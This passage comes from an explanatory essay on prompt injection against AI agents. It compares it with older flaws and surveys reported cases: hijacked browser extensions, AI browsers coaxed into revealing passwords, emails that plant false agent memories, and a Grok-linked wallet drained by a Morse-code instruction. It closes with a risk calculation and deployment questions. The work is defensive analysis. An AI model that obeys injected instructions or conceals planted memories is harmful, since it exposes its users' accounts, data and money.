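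Both explanations are partly right, because they apply to different kinds of harm. Destroying a turbine takes engineering skill, and that barrier doesn't depend on luck. Stopping a pump takes almost no skill, so for most of this period exposed pumps were safe mainly because nobody wanted to stop them. The FBI thinks Iranian-affiliated attacks increased in 2026 because of hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. The pumps had been just as easy to reach the year before. A town can keep a spare day's water in its tower, but it can't influence whether a foreign government decides to attack it.

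AI may reduce this protection further. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The tools automate the steps of an intrusion, from finding a way in to stealing data, but people still choose the targets. CISA says the tools have made attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026). In one campaign, AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' cloud accounts.

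Speed matters a great deal for exposed controllers. An attacker who once had to work through them one at a time could try thousands, and would need no new technique against a device without a password. The campaigns against cloud accounts don't show whether AI can also supply the engineering knowledge needed to wreck a machine. If it can, the better of the two reasons for the lack of serious damage will weaken.

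### The time that isolation bought

Isolation let owners use insecure controllers for several decades, mostly without incident, and cost far less than replacing them. Plants lost that isolation gradually, as they added remote access for technicians, connections that sent production figures to managers, and modems in pump houses. Each connection saved someone time or money and seemed to add only a little risk. No one had to decide to end the whole plant's isolation, so no one had to weigh the risk of ending it.

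Owners and manufacturers could have replaced the equipment during those decades. Some controllers run for 30 years, so a plant that required authentication in every new controller would have been mostly secure after one generation of equipment. Instead, isolation made insecure controllers seem good enough to buy again. A controller installed in 2012, the year of Basecamp, could still be running in 2042.

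The owners who most need to replace old controls have the hardest time doing it. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote after the July attacks that "the threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal". She asked Congress for at least $3 billion in grants to state and local governments, partly to replace old controls at water plants.

Owners whose controllers have a physical switch can take a cheaper measure. US agencies advise them to leave the switch in the "run" position except during approved changes. An attacker who gets through every firewall still can't turn a switch inside a locked cabinet, and so can't change the controller's program. The attacker may still be able to send the controller an ordinary command, such as one to stop a pump.

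## Do the precedents fit AI agents?

A water company may run the same controller for 30 years, but an AI company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Agents should be easier to repair than any of the earlier systems in that respect, though they are harder in others.

| | Processors (Spectre) | Email (spoofing) | Office macros | Industrial controllers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
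| Why the flaw resists a fix | Speed depends on guessing ahead | Everyone shares the standard | Useful and harmful macros use the same commands | Owners would have to replace installed equipment | Instructions and data arrive in one stream |
| Skill an attack needs | High | Low | Low to moderate | Low to stop a pump, high to wreck a turbine | Low to try, higher to succeed against the best models |
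| Can anyone undo the harm? | No, a leaked secret stays leaked | Sometimes, if a bank recovers the payment | Partly, from backups | Usually for a stopped pump, not for a broken machine | Depends on the agent's tools |
| Who bears it | Owners of the data | Whoever believes the message | Users and employers | Operators and the people they supply | The deploying company and people whose data the agent holds |
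| Can one vendor change the default? | Only for its own chips or software | No, but the largest providers can press senders | Yes | No | Yes for a hosted agent, no for an open-source one |
| Speed of replacement | Years | Decades | Months to years | Up to 30 years | Months |
| Substitute | Slower chips | Telephone or post for important messages | Macros from trusted sources only | Controllers that check who is sending | A person, or a chatbot without tools |

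Office macros are the closest precedent. Office had trouble telling malicious macros from legitimate ones, and an AI agent has the same trouble with requests. For example, forwarding an invoice to an outside address may be routine work or theft, depending on who asked for it.

Microsoft's remedy would be hard to copy for AI agents. The company could block macros from the internet because few people needed macros from strangers, but many people want an agent to read strangers' emails and web pages and act on them. The nearest equivalent would be a default that stops an agent from sending anything or making payments once it has read outside text, and that would interrupt far more ordinary work than the macro block did.

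### Fast updates and slow repairs

In April 2026 LayerX, a security company, found that other browser extensions could give commands to Claude in Chrome. It told Anthropic on 27 April, and Anthropic released a new version nine days later, on 6 May, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*. A manufacturer of industrial controllers could not update all its customers' equipment that quickly.

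The repair was incomplete. On 21 May Manifold Security, another security company, reported that an extension could still fake a click to start one of nine preset tasks, including one that reads the user's Gmail. The Hacker News (2026) examined the version of 7 July, eight releases later, and found the faulty code still there, although Manifold thought changing a single line would fix it. Anthropic had closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. By default, users still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Hexnode (2026), which sells device-management software, noted that there were no public reports of a real attack as of 16 July.

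Vendors also disagree about what needs fixing. In July LayerX published a web page that drew six AI browsers into a pretend game and got them to hand over passwords. According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch apparently didn't work, Perplexity chose to do nothing, and three smaller companies didn't answer LayerX. A buyer can therefore learn more from how a vendor handled its last few reported flaws than from how quickly it can send out an update.

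Even a vendor that responds quickly to prompt injection will never finish fixing it. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google doesn't regard it as a problem it can solve once and leave behind. Processor makers have faced a similarly open-ended problem since 2018, but some repairs that an AI company could deliver in days take them months.

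### What an agent can reach

A macro runs only after someone opens the document, and it then has that person's permissions. An agent may stay signed in to its user's email, calendar and company accounts, and read strangers' text all day with nobody watching. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four studies from about ten days of July 2026 that broke agents in different ways, and argued that they all show attackers can exploit a model's mistakes once it has someone's accounts, a memory and the power to act.

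Browsers are an example of how much reach an agent can add. For three decades they have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, and Chrome strengthened that protection with Site Isolation after Spectre. An agent that works across websites on the user's behalf undoes this separation, as Callahan points out in a Forkast article on research by the security company Zenity Labs. The agent can carry data from one website to another even though the browser still keeps them apart. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity showed attacks on five AI browsers that could steal information and take over accounts without a click from the user, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

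An agent's memory lets an attack outlast the message that delivered it. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a single email that would make a personal agent store a false fact or preference in the notes it keeps between conversations. They counted an attack as a success only if the agent stored the falsehood, didn't mention it to the user, and let it influence a later conversation. In 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

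The attacking model practised on a copy with a similar structure and never saw the target agents' responses. Its emails also worked on other agents and got past several defences. Deleting the email doesn't remove the false memory it planted in the agent's notes, which few users ever read. Melissa persisted in a similar way in 1999 by infecting Word's standard template.

The limits on an agent can also loosen without anyone at the company deciding to loosen them. People attach agents to other software through connectors, which let the agent read or change data there. PromptArmor, a security company that offers to track changes to connectors, watched those for ChatGPT and Claude for six weeks. The interval in the title of its report, *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, is an average across all of them and implies about 6,700 changes. Many were probably harmless, but some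 gave a connector wider permissions or the power to change data it could previously only read. Industrial networks lost their isolation in much the same way, though a technician had to travel to a site such as a pump house to install a modem.

The attack success rates that vendors publish for their models don't reflect any of this. The faked click worked whichever Claude model the user had chosen, because the fault was in the extension.

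### Attacks in plain language

Spectre has no known victims, probably because criminals can steal the same secrets more easily with fraudulent emails. This is little reassurance about AI agents, because a prompt injection can itself be a fraudulent email, written in ordinary words by someone who has never studied language models.

Most such attempts will fail against the best current models. The emails that planted false memories so reliably came from a model trained for the purpose, which most criminals couldn't build. But they may not have to, because once one person builds a tool, others can use it. By August 2026, criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). A month earlier, the security company ESET had reported a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets for agents (Palmer, 2026,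 *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*).

### Windows 95 and other comparisons

Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares agents with Windows 95, which let any program do anything to any file. Thousands of applications relied on that freedom, so Microsoft couldn't remove it. Antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time. When they began looking for program files that had grown longer, for example, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused space inside the file. The problem eased only in the 2000s, when Microsoft finished moving its customers to Windows NT, a separate line of operating systems with proper barriers between programs.

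According to the same essay, the comparison is limited because engineers in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft only had to get people to use one. Nobody knows how to design a secure general-purpose agent. The Windows history is therefore a guide to how long a migration takes once a safe design exists, but it gives no reason to expect a safe design for agents.

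text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, a post by a member of Microsoft's security staff, compares prompt injection with two other flaws that mix instructions and data. One is the buffer overflow, and the other is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a script hidden in its text. Engineers developed protections against both, but the writer admits to not knowing whether a language model could keep instructions and data apart. The post also considers an agent locked in a sandbox, with no access to the user's accounts. Such an agent could do little damage, but it couldn't book a restaurant, order flowers and email a reminder either.

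Anthropic compared prompt injection with phishing when it launched its browser pilot. The comparison favours deployment, since companies operate despite phishing. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) responded to the launch by repeating his expectation that agentic browser extensions were "fatally flawed". Phishing is a fair guide to how attackers will behave but a poor one to how the damage will spread, because copies of one agent are much more likely than people to react alike. When a thousand employees receive a phishing email, some will be suspicious and warn the others.

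David C warns that engineers who compare the problem to SQL injection may expect the fix they already know, and the same warning applies to the other comparisons. For each of the older flaws, engineers could eventually separate code from data. An agent has to let text from strangers affect what it does, so engineers have to limit what the agent is able to do instead.

### What attackers have done so far

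The clearest documented loss is a theft of cryptocurrency on 4 May 2026. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had a wallet linked to an automated trading agent called Bankrbot. An attacker posted an instruction in Morse code that got the two systems to transfer 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, without the attacker needing the wallet's secret key (OECD, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, 2026).

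Grok's wallet had a limit on what it could transfer, but an outsider could raise it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that a membership token in the wallet had expanded what it could transfer. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that the attacker had sent Grok that token as a gift, and that 80% of the money came back after someone identified and contacted the attacker.

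Attempts are much more common than documented losses. Google searched monthly copies of a public web archive, each with two to three billion pages, for phrases such as "if you are an AI". It used its Gemini model to classify each match in context, and people checked the results. Most of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI systems away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude and looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, where the Grok attack took place, and a search for known phrases will miss new ones.

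Other companies found attackers with clearer aims. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered a page selling military glasses at a fake discount. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the ad that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 lists 22 techniques for building and hiding such text in *Fooling AI Agents*, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad reviewer. The security company Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites, some aimed at financial fraud. Several sites shared a template, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organized tools, but neither it nor Google saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. By July, the security company Zscaler had also found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send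 cryptocurrency, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

Legitimate businesses also try to manipulate AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) describes links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which can instruct it to remember a company as a source to recommend. This is closer to dishonest self-promotion than to theft, but the user may get biased advice for months without noticing.

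Many of the most alarming reports describe demonstrations. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by two researchers from the security company Blue41 at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They transferred €0.02 to a customer's account and put an injection in the payment's description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Bunq has since had help securing the assistant. The attacks on browsers and memories were also tests.

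Agents also cause damage without an attacker. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 such cases. Cyera sells data security, and its count isn't comparable with the few known thefts, but the cases mean a company can't assume an attacker is behind every loss. They also strengthen the argument for limiting what agents can do, because a limit that stops an agent from deleting a database also prevents accidental deletion.

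The public record probably understates successful attacks. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw on press reports, and journalists heard about the Grok theft because it happened in public, in a currency whose transfers anyone can see. A company whose agent forwarded a contract to an attacker might never find out. So far, there is public evidence that attackers are interested and have taken money at least once, but none of large-scale theft through agents.

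### A worked decision

Suppose a company's agent reads 1,000 hostile messages a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. These numbers are invented, and the company would have to replace them with its own. If the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

expected number of successes = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

The agent can pay invoices, so a successful attack costs the company $500,000. The company could buy a model that resists attacks ten times better, or it could remove the agent's ability to pay invoices, which would cut the cost of a successful attack to about $200 in staff time for cleanup.

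| Choice | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, can pay | 1 | 63% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Better model, can pay | 0.1 | 9.5% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Original model, can't pay | 1 | 63% | $200 | $200 |
| Better model, can't pay | 0.1 | 9.5% | $200 | $20 |

Removing the agent's ability to make payments reduces harm far more than using the better model, even though just as many attacks succeed. A model would have to become 2,500 times harder to fool to achieve the same reduction. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani made the same point without figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, calling a browser AI that can only summarize "low-risk".

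The conclusion reverses if automatic payment saves the company more than $499,800 a year with the original model, or more than $49,980 with the better one. A company that saves $60,000 a year in clerks' time would therefore come out ahead on average by letting the better model pay. But it would still face a 9.5% chance each year of losing $500,000, and over ten years the chance of at least one such loss is again 63%. A loss of that size might bankrupt a small builder, though a large retailer could absorb it.

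It also reverses if the restricted agent can still do serious harm. If the agent can't make payments but still holds customer records, and a leak would cost $80,000, the original model would have an expected loss of $80,000, compared with $50,000 for the better model with the power to pay. As a first step, a limit beats a tenfold better model only if it cuts the cost of a successful attack more than tenfold.

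The number of attacks matters just as much. If only ten hostile messages arrived each year, the expected loss from giving the original model the power to pay would be $5,000, and many companies would accept that. But the number may not stay at ten, because attackers weigh effort against reward, and an agent that can pay is a more rewarding target than one that can't.

Most companies also have choices in between. Software outside the model could cap the agent's payments at $1,000 a day. If someone checks the account daily, a successful attack costs at most about $1,000, and the original model's expected loss is about $1,000 a year. If nobody checks for a month, a single attack could cost $30,000.

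### What independence hides

The 63% figure depends on the assumption that each message succeeds or fails independently of the others. Without that assumption, the average would still be one success a year, but the successes could be spread differently over the years.

In the extreme case, all 1,000 messages are copies of one text and the agent treats every copy alike. There is then a 99.9% chance that none succeed and a 0.1% chance that they all do, or enough of them to empty the account. A company that plans for one loss in a typical year would be badly prepared for either outcome.

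Real attacks fall between these cases, and some evidence suggests that they cluster. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organization, published an attack on coding agents in which a note in a code library suggested running a script. The script launched a malicious program disguised as the compiled version of a harmless file. The same note worked unchanged on agents from two vendors running on four models, according to OpenMatter's *Industry Updates*. A company that uses a second vendor as a backup may therefore gain less protection than it expects, and an insurer that covers hundreds of companies could receive many of its claims at once.

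The average also mixes weak attacks with strong ones. A single email with the 87.5% success rate from the memory experiments would add as much to the expected number of successes as 875 of the messages in the example. (Planting a false memory is not the same as getting a payment, so the comparison shows only how much one good attack can matter.) If the company received an email that effective, blocking nearly all the crude messages would barely change its risk.

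### Questions for a company to answer

The company rarely knows how many attacks to expect or how many will succeed. It can find out much more about the damage a successful attack would do.

The company should start by finding the worst action the agent's permissions allow, which its job description may not mention. An agent that "summarizes invoices" may also have a connector that can pay them. The company should also consider combinations of permissions, such as reading private files and sending messages, and check who can add permissions, because in Grok's case a stranger could.

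Then it should ask how soon someone would notice that action and whether anyone could undo it. Staff can restore deleted files from a backup, and a bank may recall a payment within hours, but nobody can recall a leaked medical record. If the agent has a memory, someone must be able to inspect it and reset it to an earlier state.

A company that uses an AI agent may have to bear losses from prompt injection itself, because the vendor's contract and the company's own insurance may both exclude them. Some of the harm may fall on people who signed neither, such as customers whose letters the agent has read. A company that ignores this harm when deciding how much power to give the agent will give it too much. Regulators may eventually decide who bears some of these losses. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has warned companies building AI agents that they may need its authorization, as Constantin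 reports in the article on Deliverance AI.

In Claude in Chrome, the user controlled the default and could switch on a mode now called "Skip all approvals". With that mode on, Manifold's faked click worked silently instead of needing the user's consent. An employer should find out whether its administrators can lock such a setting, whether a vendor's update can change it, and what happens when a safeguard fails. McNeil told Constantin that Deliverance's platform blocks requests by default if a safety check isn't working, which is safer than letting them through but will sometimes stop legitimate work.

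Finally, the company should decide before deployment what would make it withdraw the agent. The trigger could be a confirmed theft, a new permission that nobody approved, or a reported flaw that the vendor leaves open for more than 30 days. Claude in Chrome would have met the last condition, since the flaw that Manifold reported on 21 May was still open 54 days later. Somebody needs the authority to stop the agent at once, without first proving that an attack took place. The staff also need to remember how to do the work themselves. Plymouth could run its water system by hand during the July attacks because its workers still knew how.
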